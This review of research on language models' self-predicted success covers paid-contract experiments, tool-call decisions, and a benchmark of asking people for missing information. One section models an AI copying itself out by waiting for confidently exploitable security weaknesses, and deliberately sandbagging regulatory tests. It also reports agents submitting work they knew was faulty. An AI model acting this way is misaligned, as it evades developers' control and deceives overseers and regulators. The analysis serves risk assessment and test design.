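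The value of such choices also depends on the share of tasks that are solvable, f. The average profit is fa − (1 − f)b. Accepting 65% of the solvable contracts and 35% of the others beats accepting everything only if f is below 65%, and beats declining everything only if f is above 35%. When 90% of tasks are solvable, accepting everything earns 80 cents a contract, while the selective policy earns 55. Barkan and colleagues likewise found in their data that, even with the best threshold, the models' estimates were useful only over a fairly narrow middle range of f.

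### What the models learned from failing

The models differed widely in how they responded to their own results. The table compares the first contract with the ninth, averaged over the 512 sequences.

| Model | AUROC | Average predicted success | Contracts accepted | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | rose slightly | hardly changed | hardly changed | stayed near zero |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | did not improve | fell somewhat, but stayed above 50% | fell to about 50% by the fifth contract | rose |
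| Other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 | rose slightly at most | stayed above 50% | fell | rose greatly |

With perfect self-knowledge, a model would accept half the contracts and predict 50% success on average. Sonnet 3.5 reached that acceptance rate, but its predictions were still too high. Because its AUROC did not improve, its profit must have come from an existing ability to tell solvable contracts from unsolvable ones. At first, it accepted so many contracts that this ability made little difference. As it became more cautious, it declined a larger share of the unsolvable contracts than of the solvable ones, because it tended to be less confident about the unsolvable ones.

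Barkan and colleagues found the same explanation for the other models whose profits rose sharply. AUROC improved somewhat for most models but fell for several of the smaller ones. More capable models tended to learn better from experience, with exceptions such as Claude Opus 4, which did worse than all the Sonnet models.

A small drop in stated confidence can cause a large drop in acceptance if many estimates lie close to the model's threshold. Suppose that a model accepts only contracts with an estimated success chance of at least 80%, and that most of its estimates are between 80% and 89%. If it lowers every estimate by 10 points after failures, it will decline most of the contracts it used to accept, even though its average estimate is still above 70%.

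These averages show that the models became more cautious over a session, but they don't show that failures caused the change. A model might also become cautious because the conversation has grown longer, or because the instructions keep reminding it to reflect. One could test this by giving some models false reports of success and seeing whether they still declined more contracts. The learning is also temporary, because it depends on earlier contracts being in view. In a new session without that record, a model would return to its earlier behavior.

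### Whether the estimates or the decisions were at fault

A model can lose money because its estimates are wrong or because it doesn't act on them. To tell which, Barkan and colleagues grouped the decisions by the model's profit so far and looked for a level of stated confidence above which the model accepted contracts and below which it declined them. Nearly all the decisions fitted such a threshold.

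The threshold also gives an estimate of how much a model dislikes losses. At a threshold p, the model should be indifferent between accepting and declining. If u(w) is the value it places on a total profit of w dollars, then

p · u(w + 1) + (1 − p) · u(w − 1) = u(w).

A threshold of 80% means that losing the next dollar matters four times as much as gaining one. Someone who cared only about average profit would have a threshold of 50%. All the models were risk-averse, demanding better odds than that, though most were less risk-averse once they had lost more than two dollars.

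Barkan and colleagues concluded that the models' decisions were roughly rational given their estimates of their chances of success, but that those estimates were too high. GPT-4.1's lack of profit fits this account, since a model that expects to succeed at nearly every contract has good reason to accept nearly all of them. More accurate estimates would then improve its choices even if it kept making them the same way.

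The evidence for rationality is weaker than it first appears, however. The researchers checked that each model's value function rises with profit, as a rational agent's should, but the equation guarantees this for any threshold between 0 and 1. The check therefore adds no evidence once a threshold has been found. A model that accepts almost every contract will also fit a low threshold almost automatically. Finally, each model wrote its estimate just before its decision, in the same reply, which may have made the two agree more.

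The stakes also never changed. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* varied the penalty for a mistake. As the penalty rose, the models' stated confidence barely changed, yet they failed to decline more often. The two results are compatible because a model can follow a consistent confidence threshold at one set of stakes and fail to raise it when the penalty rises.

It is also unclear how the successful models became more cautious. An earlier workshop abstract, *Do LLMs Know What They Are Capable Of?*, reported that the Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 improved "by increasing their risk aversion". The later paper attributes the drop in acceptance to a modest fall in overconfidence among models that were already risk-averse. The later explanation fits the thresholds better, because a threshold that rose during the session would not have fitted early and late decisions equally well.

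A model that isn't loss-averse could also have a high threshold if it has learned that its stated 80% really means about 50%, and corrects for this when deciding without changing the number it states. Its choices would look the same as a loss-averse model's, but the two might choose differently if developers later fixed the estimates. The first model could stop discounting its estimates, while the loss-averse one might keep its 80% threshold and turn down a contract with a true 70% chance of success, which is worth 40 cents on average.

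### Confidence during a longer job

The third experiment used 499 software-repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Each agent could make up to 70 tool calls, usually more than enough, and after every call it estimated its chance of success. The researchers told each agent that they would judge it on the accuracy of these estimates. The experiment tested five OpenAI models and five Claude models. Four of the ten were set to reason before acting, which was possible here because an agent cannot solve these tasks by thinking alone.

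All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average as they worked, although Barkan and colleagues had expected the estimates to improve as the agents learned more about each task. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, became substantially less overconfident. The reasoning models were no less overconfident than the others and no better at discrimination.

The Sonnet models' discrimination between tasks they would solve and tasks they would fail first improved, then fell below its starting level. Their confidence rose quickly on the tasks they would solve and slowly on the tasks they would fail, so the gap widened at first and then shrank. Several of them discriminated significantly better when asked to reflect on their submitted answer. Most of the OpenAI models improved as they worked, but GPT-5.1 with reasoning did not. Overall, only four of the ten models discriminated significantly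 better after finishing than after the first call.

One possible reason is that each step looks like progress. An agent fixing the online shop's double charges will have read more files and changed more code after forty calls than after ten, even if it has misunderstood the fault. In Hathidara's household tasks, failed attempts tended to run longer than successful ones. If that is also true of software repair, an agent should usually become less confident as a run gets longer.

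### Estimates from newer models

The models in these experiments are now old. The Sonnet 3.5 version dates from October 2024, GPT-4.5 from February 2025, GPT-4.1 from April 2025, and the newest, GPT-5.1, from November 2025. Later studies measure how accurately models predict their success, but not whether they learn from a series of failures on paid contracts.

In later results, overconfidence is no longer universal. In *MarketBench* (2026), six models predicted their success on 93 software repairs from SWE-bench Lite. Each solved between 75% and 81% of them, but their average predictions ranged from 61% to 93%. Gemini 3 Pro Preview was sharply overconfident, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini underestimated themselves. The models' success rates were too similar to explain such different predictions.

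The experiment also turned these estimates into bids for work. A model's lowest acceptable price is the one at which it expects to break even:

price = (running cost + penalty × (1 − p)) / p.

Suppose models bid at auction for a job that costs 10 cents to run and carries a $1 penalty for failure. A model that states a 93% chance of success would bid 18 cents, and one that states 61% would bid about 80 cents. If both really succeed 78% of the time, they need 41 cents to break even. The overconfident model would win the job because of its lower bid and lose about 18 cents on average, while the underconfident one would miss work it could do at a profit.

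Better allocation could also improve results. On 50 tasks that all six models attempted, GPT-5.2 solved the most, with 37. Assigning each task to a model that could solve it would have raised the total to 42. None of the models solved the other eight, so better allocation would not have helped with those.

Harder tasks can make overconfidence worse. In *Blind Spots*, three models estimated their chances of success from the instructions alone. All three lowered their predictions on the harder set of computer-terminal tasks, but their success rates fell further, so their overconfidence grew by two or three points. The open model GLM-5.2, by far the largest of the three, was the least overconfident.

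Coding agents also differ in how they rate their finished work. All the agents in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) overestimated their success. When models scored their own programs in *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026), Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 scored themselves too high, while the newer Opus 5 usually scored itself too low.

### How better self-prediction could increase risk

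The ability to choose profitable contracts could also help an AI system choose harmful actions that are likely to succeed. Barkan and colleagues modelled three such cases, using the models' BigCodeBench estimates to calculate what would happen if the models acted on their confidence. The models did not carry out any of these actions.

The first case is acquiring resources, which the contracts model directly. An AI gathering money or computing power, for itself or for a criminal user, has to avoid expensive failures. Overconfidence limits what it can gain, but a person who knows its record could set a better threshold for accepting work, as the researchers did for GPT-4.1. In the later contract experiment, Sonnet 3.5 made a similar adjustment based on its own results, without anyone setting the threshold.

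Another danger is that an AI might escape its developer's control by copying itself to an outside computer. Suppose it finds a series of security weaknesses, can exploit 10% of them undetected, and is shut down after any failed attempt. If it tries one at random, it has a 10% chance of escaping. Now suppose it waits for a weakness it feels especially sure about, and it feels this way about 9% of those it can exploit and 4% of the rest. Out of 1,000 weaknesses, it would feel sure about 45 and could exploit 9 of them, so its first attempt would have a 20% chance of success.

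Overconfidence gives little protection here, because an AI whose estimates are all too high can still wait for the highest ones. Its success then depends on how well those estimates identify its real chances. In the calculation, many of the models were about twice as likely to escape as they would have been by choosing at random, though newer and more capable models showed no upward trend. These figures are rough because most models gave their highest confidence to only 50 to 100 tasks, and a few to far fewer. Writing correct Python functions is also a poor substitute for writing malicious code that monitors fail to notice.

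The last case is sandbagging, which means deliberately scoring below one's true ability on a test. An AI might do this to avoid restrictions that apply above a certain score. Suppose it can answer 50% of the questions but believes it can answer 80%, and wants to score 40%. It deliberately fails half the questions, expecting to get 40% right, but gets only 25%, and such an unexpectedly low score could reveal the sandbagging.

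The researchers calculated that every model aiming for GPT-4.1's score would have scored below Llama Scout, the weakest model tested. Calibration matters most here because the AI has to predict its total score. Better calibration would therefore make sandbagging harder to detect. Newer Claude models came closer to their targets than older ones.

Barkan and colleagues recommend that tests used for regulation include very hard questions, because an AI that can answer every question can't overestimate itself and so could hit its target exactly. They also advise giving the AI as little information as possible about its performance during the test. Withholding this information would not stop a person who knows the AI's true record from helping it choose how many questions to fail. It also would not stop a future model from learning during training that language models tend to be overconfident,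 and adjusting its estimates.

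## Deciding when to call a tool

An agent should call a tool when the call raises its chance of a right answer by more than the call costs. The cost includes fees, waiting time and the extra text that the model then has to process. Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, write the rule as

chance with the tool − chance without it > cost of the call / value of a right answer.

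Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer scores 0, and each tool call deducts 0.10. A model that is right 90% of the time alone and 95% of the time with the tool averages 0.90 points by answering directly and 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85 by calling the tool, so it should answer directly. If it is right 40% of the time alone and 85% with the tool, it averages 0.40 by answering directly and 0.75 by calling the tool, so it should call.

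Low confidence alone does not justify a tool call. If a call would raise a model's chance of answering correctly only from 40% to 45%, the model should answer directly. A penalty for wrong answers makes the call worth more.

Overuse means calling a tool when the gain is too small to justify the call, and underuse means answering directly when the gain is large enough. Bad estimates can cause either. For example, if a model that is right 90% of the time without the tool estimates that it is right only 70% of the time, and that it would always be right with the tool, it expects a gain of 30 percentage points and calls the tool.

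### Too many calls and too few

In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) compared when four small open models called a tool with when they needed one. The models had a calculator for 4,000 arithmetic problems and a search tool for 817 factual questions. The researchers first had each model try every question ten times without the tool, and counted the tool as necessary for that model if any answer was wrong. The table gives the errors of two models as shares of all questions.

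| Model | Questions | Called without need | Needed the tool but did not call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | arithmetic | 38.2% | 3.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | factual | 13.2% | 17.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | arithmetic | 15.0% | 39.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | factual | 12.7% | 20.1% |

By this standard, the four models got 27% to 54% of the arithmetic decisions and 31% to 42% of the factual ones wrong. Qwen3-8B overused the calculator but more often underused search, so a general eagerness to use tools doesn't explain the errors. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) notes that recent studies mostly look for overuse, so they would miss the Llama model's main fault, which is underuse.

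The standard is strict, however. A model that is right 90% of the time has about a 65% chance of making at least one mistake in ten tries, so it will usually count as needing the tool, even though the same model should not call it in the first example above. The figures therefore show that calls do not follow need, but they do not measure how much value is lost to calling errors.

Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured the loss directly in *To Call or Not to Call* by running each model without a tool, with a tool it had to use, and with a tool it could choose whether to use. They asked GPT-5.5 to describe 500 people, places and other subjects taken from real chats, and scored its answers for factual accuracy. It scored 0.85 without web search, 0.86 when it had to search, and 0.85 when it could choose, in which case it searched for 32% of the questions. Picking the better of the no-search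 and forced-search answers to each question would have scored 0.94.

That last figure overstates what better judgement could achieve, because choosing after seeing both answers also benefits from luck. If two independent attempts at a right-or-wrong question each succeed 85% of the time, at least one succeeds about 98% of the time, even if neither uses a tool.

### How training on correctness inflates tool use

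Zeng and colleagues attribute part of the overuse to reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer. They trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes to solve mathematics problems with a Python interpreter, giving +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The 7-billion-parameter model went from 2.2 to 6.8 calls per problem on AIME, a competition for strong American school students.

This reward doesn't penalize tool calls, even though they burden users, so the right-hand side of the rule is zero. The model is therefore responding correctly to the reward when it makes a call for any improvement, even a hundredth of a percentage point.

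To judge how many of the calls could be useful, Zeng and colleagues sampled 1,024 attempts per problem from each model as it was before reinforcement learning. For each problem, they took the largest number of calls used in a successful attempt, then averaged these numbers over all the problems. They treat this average as an upper bound on reasonable tool use, and the trained models consistently exceeded it.

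The bound is generous in one way, because a successful attempt may include useless calls. But it is based on the earlier model's behavior, and the trained model can solve problems that the earlier one could not. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 10% to 40%, and some of the extra calls may have contributed to that increase.

Zeng and colleagues got better evidence of waste by continuing the training with a penalty of 0.05 per call on right answers. If the model has a 90% chance of success without a call, making one increases its expected reward only if it raises that chance above about 92%. The table lists accuracy, then calls per problem. GSM8K is a set of school word problems.

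| Model and reward | GSM8K | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, correctness only | 92.3%, 2.2 | 40.0%, 4.5 | 23.3%, 8.6 |
| 7B, with penalty | 92.4%, 0.3 | 35.8%, 2.3 | 24.2%, 2.5 |
| 32B, correctness only | 94.1%, 0.5 | 56.9%, 3.2 | 54.7%, 4.1 |
| 32B, with penalty | 94.9%, 0.1 | 59.2%, 1.5 | 53.3%, 1.7 |

The models made far fewer tool calls, and their accuracy hardly changed, since a three-point difference on an AIME paper is less than one problem. They learned this from a simple penalty on calls, without estimating their own chances of success. Even so, the 7B model cut its calls by 86% on the easy problems and by only 49% on AIME 2024, so a penalty can teach a model to keep more of its calls for hard problems.

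A flat penalty on tool calls can also discourage useful ones. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) therefore gives each task a budget that grows with the number of steps in a reference solution, and penalises only the calls beyond it. Removing this penalty lowered the combined score on three benchmarks by about 9 points. The gain from the penalty came from information about the task, without any self-assessment by the model.

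Models sometimes call tools even when doing so makes them less accurate, and the lack of a penalty for calls does not explain this. Zeng and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 tool calls on problems it solved more than 90% of the time without tools, and that tools lowered its accuracy on such problems. On problems it almost never solved without tools, it often made no calls. The researchers conclude that models misjudge their own knowledge.

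To correct this, they trained models to prefer solutions with at most one tool call over solutions to the same problem that used many. Qwen3-8B made 23% fewer calls and its average accuracy rose by 1 point, while a 32B model made 83% fewer calls and its average accuracy rose by 3 points. Zeng and colleagues attribute these results to the models' better awareness of what they know. But the models may have just learned to make fewer calls, since the training examples favoured that, and the experiment has no comparison that separates the two explanations.

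### Separate rewards for accuracy and efficiency

Yan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Act Wisely*, argue against combining accuracy and tool use in a single reward. They start from GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that compares several attempts at the same question. GRPO calculates each attempt's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward, then dividing by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely.

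If a single reward includes a heavy penalty for calls, a quick wrong answer can earn almost as much as a right answer that took many calls. If the penalty is light, differences in correctness account for nearly all the variation in reward and drown out the differences in tool use. Yan and colleagues' method, HDPO (hierarchical decoupled policy optimization), keeps the two apart until the last step:

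1. The model attempts each question 16 times, with access to Python, text search and image search.
2. Each attempt earns an accuracy reward of 0.9 for a right answer and 0.1 for following the required format.
3. Each right attempt also earns an efficiency reward of 1/(T + 1), where T is its number of calls. This gives 1 for no calls, 0.5 for one and 0.25 for three. Wrong attempts earn nothing.
4. The algorithm computes an accuracy advantage across all 16 attempts, and an efficiency advantage across the right ones only. If fewer than two are right, the efficiency advantage is zero.
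5. It updates the model using both advantages, with a weight of 1 for accuracy and 0.15 for efficiency.

The table works this through for an invented group of four attempts, all in the required format.

| Attempt | Calls | Accuracy advantage | Efficiency advantage | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0 | +0.58 | +1.34 | +0.78 |
| Right | 1 | +0.58 | −0.27 | +0.54 |
| Right | 3 | +0.58 | −1.07 | +0.42 |
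| Wrong | 0 | −1.73 | 0 | −1.73 |

Training reinforces all three correct attempts, most strongly the one without tool calls, and gives the wrong attempt no credit for being quick. Early in training, when few attempts are correct, accuracy drives almost every update. The efficiency reward has more influence as the model improves.

The case against a single reward is weaker than Yan and colleagues suggest. When every attempt in a group is right, the accuracy rewards are equal, so only the penalty differs between attempts, and dividing by the standard deviation scales it up to full strength even if it is tiny. Zeng and colleagues cut tool calls by more than half with a single reward. HDPO was not tested against a reward of that kind, so its advantage is unproven.

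Yan and colleagues used HDPO to train Metis, an agent that works with images and text, from the open model Qwen3-VL-8B. Metis had a tool-call rate of 2%, compared with 98% for an otherwise identical agent trained with GRPO for accuracy alone, and it was also more accurate. The first three tests below cover fine detail in images, CharXiv covers scientific charts, and MathVista covers mathematics in pictures.

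| Test | Starting model | Accuracy reward only | Metis |
|---|---|---|---|
| V* Bench | 86.4% | 88.7% | 91.1% |
| HRBench-4K | 78.9% | 81.0% | 83.5% |
| HRBench-8K | 74.6% | 79.2% | 82.0% |
| CharXiv, reasoning | 46.3% | 51.0% | 54.1% |
| MathVista | 76.3% | 76.9% | 78.0% |

Metis also beat most other open agents. The earlier agent DeepEyesV2 scored 48.9% on the CharXiv questions. But SenseNova-MARS-8B did better than Metis on V* Bench, with 92.2%. Metis averaged 66.9% on five mathematics and logic tests, against 59.4% for its starting model, but most of that gain came from WeMath, where the score rose from 38.8% to 65.2%.

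The middle column of the table is the most useful comparison because the two trained agents differ only in their efficiency weight. Adding the efficiency reward raised accuracy by 1.1 to 3.1 points, so it improved more than efficiency. The size of the gain is less certain, because raising the weight from 0.15 to 0.20 lowered the V* Bench score to 87.4%, below that of the agent trained for accuracy alone.

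These results don't establish that Metis can judge when it needs a tool. Its call rate of 2% is close to that of an agent that never calls tools, which wouldn't need this ability. Metis also had instructions to avoid unnecessary calls. Yan and colleagues do give examples in which it searched for a fact it lacked or enlarged a part of a chart that was hard to read. A stronger test would measure how much Metis's accuracy drops without tools, or check whether its few calls are on questions it would otherwise get wrong.

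### Reading the need for a tool from inside the model

Methods other than training can also change when a model calls a tool. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) first tried giving models instructions. Their benchmark, When2Tool, has 18 kinds of task, each with easy, medium and hard versions. The tasks test whether a model can do a calculation, recall a fact or follow a long procedure without mistakes. A hard factual question, for example, is about an invented event, so the model has to look up the answer.

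When not told how often to use tools, six Qwen and Llama models each made between 2,100 and 4,400 calls on 2,250 single-step tasks. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on the 750 easy tasks. Not all calls on easy tasks were wasteful, because the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, could solve only 37% of easy tasks without a tool.

Telling the models that tools were expensive and should be used sparingly removed useful calls along with useless ones. For every 100 fewer calls, Qwen3-4B gave about 17 fewer right answers on easy tasks and 42 fewer on hard ones. The two Llama models made fewer calls without losing accuracy overall. Asking models to reason first about whether they needed a tool lowered Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 83% to 48%, because it described its plan to call a tool but never made the call.

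Sun and colleagues then looked for a better signal in the models' hidden states, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. They had each model attempt 900 training tasks without tools and labelled the ones it failed as needing a tool. For each task, they recorded the hidden states at the last word of the input, before the model began its reply. They then trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of these numbers, to predict the labels.

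The probe's AUROC was 0.89 to 0.96 on new tasks from the same benchmark. When the researchers applied Qwen3-4B's probe to six other question sets without retraining, AUROC fell to between 0.67 and 0.80, so part of the signal was specific to the benchmark.

To control the calls, they used the probe to choose the first sentence of the model's reply. If the predicted need for a tool was below a threshold, the reply began by stating that the model could solve the task directly. Otherwise, it began by stating that the model needed a tool. The model wrote the rest and could still do the opposite. The table gives the results at a threshold of 0.5.

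| Model | Accuracy, default | Accuracy, with probe | Calls per 100 tasks, default | Calls per 100 tasks, with probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 88.2% | 88.3% | 120 | 95 |
| Qwen3-4B | 89.2% | 88.5% | 94 | 58 |
| Qwen3-14B | 93.7% | 92.4% | 98 | 55 |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.1% | 90.1% | 107 | 51 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.5% | 69.7% | 165 | 106 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83.1% | 88.3% | 195 | 128 |

On average, calls fell by 38% and accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. If avoiding a call is worth a tenth of a right answer, the avoided calls are worth 0.048 right answers per task, more than the 0.017 lost through lower accuracy. For Llama-3.1-8B, the loss of 0.098 exceeds the gain of 0.059.

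The gain for Llama-3.3-70B probably has little to do with the probe. The model's accuracy stayed between 88% and 89% at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, and its number of calls barely changed, because it mostly did not follow the instruction in the opening sentence. When the researchers forced it to follow the probe, its accuracy at the 0.5 threshold was only 56%.

Cheng and colleagues also trained probes, and found that most bad decisions arose after the stage at which the probe could correctly read whether a tool was needed. When the probe decided when to call the tool, Qwen3-8B's share of mismatched decisions on new arithmetic problems fell from 42% to 9%. On factual questions it fell only from 30% to 20%, perhaps because the difficulty of an obscure question is harder to recognize than that of a long sum.

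The network contains information about when the model needs a tool, but the probe needed hundreds of graded examples to learn how to extract it, and the model may have no way of using it. The evidence therefore shows that the model and probe together can identify when a tool is needed. This is a narrower claim than both teams' conclusion that models know when they need a tool and fail to act on it.

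### Fewer calls or better-chosen calls

Sun and colleagues nearly isolated the value of self-knowledge by comparing ways of deciding when Qwen3-4B should call a tool that led to about the same number of calls. They kept the same opening sentences but replaced the probe with other signals. One was the model's answer when asked whether it could solve the task without tools, and another was the probability that its reply would begin with a tool call. The number of calls per 100 tasks is in brackets.

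| Signal | Accuracy with more calls | Accuracy with fewer calls |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 90.4% (76) | 88.5% (58) |
| Asking the model | 87.1% (76) | 85.5% (62) |
| Probability of a call | 85.6% (76) | 82.9% (60) |

At 76 calls, using the probe made the model 3.3 points more accurate than asking the model directly. The probe also beat the default setting, which reached 89.2% with 94 calls. A general reduction in calls cannot explain these differences. Verbal confidence was also less accurate than the probe, reaching 82.4% with 52 calls, while the probe reached 84.8% with 46.

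Wu and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. Gemma3-27B searched for 92% of the questions in the description task when free to choose. When the researchers limited it to 40% by allowing its first searches and blocking the rest, which is close to choosing at random, it scored 0.67. It scored 0.71 when they instead chose the same number of searches using a probe that estimates whether a search is needed. But with searches limited to 20% of questions, GPT-OSS-120B scored higher with its own choices (0.68) than with the probe (0.66).

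The probe might still be detecting how hard a task looks rather than whether the model can do it. Sun and colleagues trained a second probe only to tell easy tasks from hard ones. It reached 82.2% accuracy with 47 calls, compared with 84.8% and 46 for the original. This suggests that the model's own record of success adds useful information. However, the second probe had fewer training examples, and the researchers accept that surface difficulty may explain part of the signal. A sharper test, like Kadavath and colleagues' comparison of two models, would check whether one model's hidden states predict another's failures equally well.

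The benefit was also less clear outside the benchmark. On HotpotQA, the probe cut Qwen3-4B's searches from 802 to 404 over 250 questions, and accuracy rose from 26.0% to 28.8%, a difference of seven questions. But telling the model it must use the tool cut searches to 367 with no loss of accuracy. Most of the reduction therefore came from avoiding repeated searches, which does not require knowing when to search.

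Even a perfect estimate of whether a model needs help would not settle whether it should call a tool. Wu and colleagues distinguish need, which depends on the model and the task, from utility, which also depends on what the tool returns and how well the model uses it. Their probes of the model's hidden states predicted need much better than utility. On word problems with very large numbers, Llama-3.2-3B often failed to use a calculator properly, even when it needed help. It scored 14% when limited to using the calculator on 20% of the problems, and 2% when it used the calculator on 97%. When calls were based on the probe for need, 86% of the problems went to the calculator, and the model scored 10%.

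## Asking a person for missing information

An agent can't use a tool to find out whether the online shop's owner wants automatic refunds. If, as before, a success gains 1 point and a failure loses 3, an answer that raises the chance of success from 50% to 90% is worth 1.6 points, minus a penalty for interrupting the owner. To ask for it, the agent must notice that it is missing information and realise that it can't get that information on its own.

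### Tasks with hidden gaps

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests agents' ability to ask a person for missing information. The team works at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers. Half of the 300 tasks are software repairs, and half are questions that the agent answers by writing an SQL database query. Annotators put three to five gaps into each task, 1,131 in all. About 42% of the gaps are missing facts, such as a request to count "quick pit stops" that doesn't define "quick". Another 36% are ambiguous requests, and the remaining 22% are contradictions, such as a question about schools in northern California that names southern ones.

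The annotators rejected any gap that an experienced engineer could fill with a common default, such as three retries, and any gap whose answer was in the files. The agent has a tool for asking a person about the remaining gaps. A language model, Llama-3.3-70B, plays that person and compares each question with a list of the task's gaps. If the question targets one of them, the tool returns the answer. Otherwise it returns "irrelevant question". Each question can fill at most one gap.

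Agents find most gaps in their information only while working. Claude Opus 4.6 found 11% of the gaps when it could read the description of a database task but not look at the database, compared with 61% when it had full access. An agent therefore can't do well by asking all its questions at the start.

### Scoring the questions

The benchmark's main measure, Ask-F1, combines recall, the share of a task's gaps that the agent's questions fill, with precision, the share of its questions that target a gap. It is the harmonic mean of the two:

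Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Trinh and colleagues give the example of an agent that asks fifty questions and fills four of five gaps. Its recall is 80% and its precision is 4/50 = 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.08 × 0.8 / 0.88 = 14.5%. An agent that filled the same four gaps with five questions would score 80%.

When every useful question fills a different gap, the formula reduces to 2k / (n + g), where k is the number of gaps filled, n the number of questions and g the number of gaps in the task. One more question then raises the expected score if its chance of filling a new gap is more than half the current score. For example, an agent at 40% raises its expected score by asking any question with a better than 20% chance of filling a new gap. This threshold doesn't account for how long the shop's owner would take to answer, or how much harm a wrong guess would do,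 such as refunding the wrong customers.

### How far success falls

Four models attempted each task three times, and a task counted as passed if at least one attempt succeeded. In one condition the models had all the missing information from the start, and in another they had to decide what to ask.

| Model | Tasks | Passed, full information | Passed, had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
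| GPT-5.3-Codex | database | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | database | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | database | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | database | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | software | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | software | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
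| Gemini 3.1 Pro | software | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | software | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

Scores fall so steeply partly because an agent needs every missing answer to pass a task. If it finds each of four independent gaps 60% of the time, it finds all four only 13% of the time (0.6⁴). Over three independent attempts, it would find all four at least once 34% of the time. That is close to the database scores of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6, which each found about 60% of the gaps. GPT-5.4 found 23% of the gaps, so by the same calculation it should pass fewer than 1% of the database tasks, but it passed 17%. Either its useful questions clustered in a few tasks or it sometimes guessed correctly.

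Because of compounding, a moderate improvement in asking can also greatly increase success. If the agent found each gap 80% of the time instead of 60%, the same calculation would give 79% instead of 34%. Scores have risen quickly. As of early December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 passes 80% of the tasks on Scale Labs' leaderboard for *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Claude Fable 5.2 77% and Grok 4.7 76%. The four models tested in April passed between 77% and 87% when given full information, averaged over both kinds of task.

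Some of the increase may come from changes in the testing. Opus 4.6 scored 24% in the paper but has 38% on the leaderboard, and Scale Labs does not explain the difference. GPT-5.4 rose only from 9% to 10%, so changes in the testing seem unlikely to explain most of the gap between the April models and the current leaders.

### Missing the gap, asking badly and submitting anyway

Trinh and colleagues had a language model classify the causes of more than 3,600 failed runs. The GPT models mostly failed to detect that anything was missing, and asked only one or two questions per task. In one run, GPT-5.4 built its query on a column called economic_resilience, even though the documentation stated that the column did not exist in the production database. Gemini 3.1 Pro detected more gaps in the database tasks, but its questions were broad. It averaged 6.6 per task, and barely a third were useful.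 Opus 4.6 used two to five times as much text as the other models, and often explored at length without running the query it needed.

Opus 4.6 also sometimes submitted an answer after recognising that it was stuck, so its monitoring had worked but it didn't act on the result. Trinh and colleagues found this in 45% of its "alignment" failures, which are runs in which an agent pursues the wrong goal or invents information.

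However, the figure comes from only 9 of 20 database runs, and the agent had no tool for asking questions in those runs. When Opus 4.6 did have the tool, it submitted work despite clear evidence of a fault in 8 of 20 failures. GPT-5.3-Codex did the same in 12 of 34 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 11 of 35, but only Opus 4.6 stated outright that the task was impossible.

### Training a model to ask

Trinh and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train the open model Qwen3-32B to ask better questions. They trained one version on 120 database tasks and another on 120 software tasks, and kept 30 tasks of each kind for testing. Each question added 0.3 to the reward if it targeted a gap in the task's information and subtracted 0.1 if it was irrelevant or repeated an earlier question. At the end of each run, the model also received a reward equal to the fraction of the gaps it had found.

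In a task with four gaps, a useful question therefore earned 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55. Asking increased the expected reward whenever the chance of addressing a new gap was above about 15%, so the reward encouraged many speculative questions. Unlike the calibration rewards described earlier, it did not use a stated probability. It also gave no credit for solving the task.

Precision and recall both rose on the test tasks, and the model passed more of them. The training did not reward passing, so the better questions probably caused the higher pass rate. Training on database tasks also improved the model's questions on software tasks, and vice versa, though these gains were smaller.

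Trinh and colleagues conclude from the transfer that the model learned to detect uncertainty it could not resolve by itself. But every task in training and testing had at least three gaps. The model could have learned that something is always missing, and that the simulated person answers narrow questions and rejects broad ones. Both lessons would carry over from databases to software. The rise in precision rules out indiscriminate asking, but not this explanation. To rule it out, the researchers would have to give the trained model complete tasks and see whether it refrained from asking.

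### What the choice of tasks decides in advance

Trinh and colleagues accepted a task only if models without the asking tool passed it at most 5% of the time and at least one model passed it about 90% of the time when given all the missing information. A capable model that never asks will therefore lose almost its whole score. The size of this drop reflects how the researchers selected the tasks as well as how poorly the models judged when to ask.

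In ordinary work, many requests are complete, and an agent can fill many of the remaining gaps with a sensible guess. If one job in ten had gaps like those in HiL-Bench, raising success on those jobs from 24% to 80% would raise overall success by less than six percentage points.

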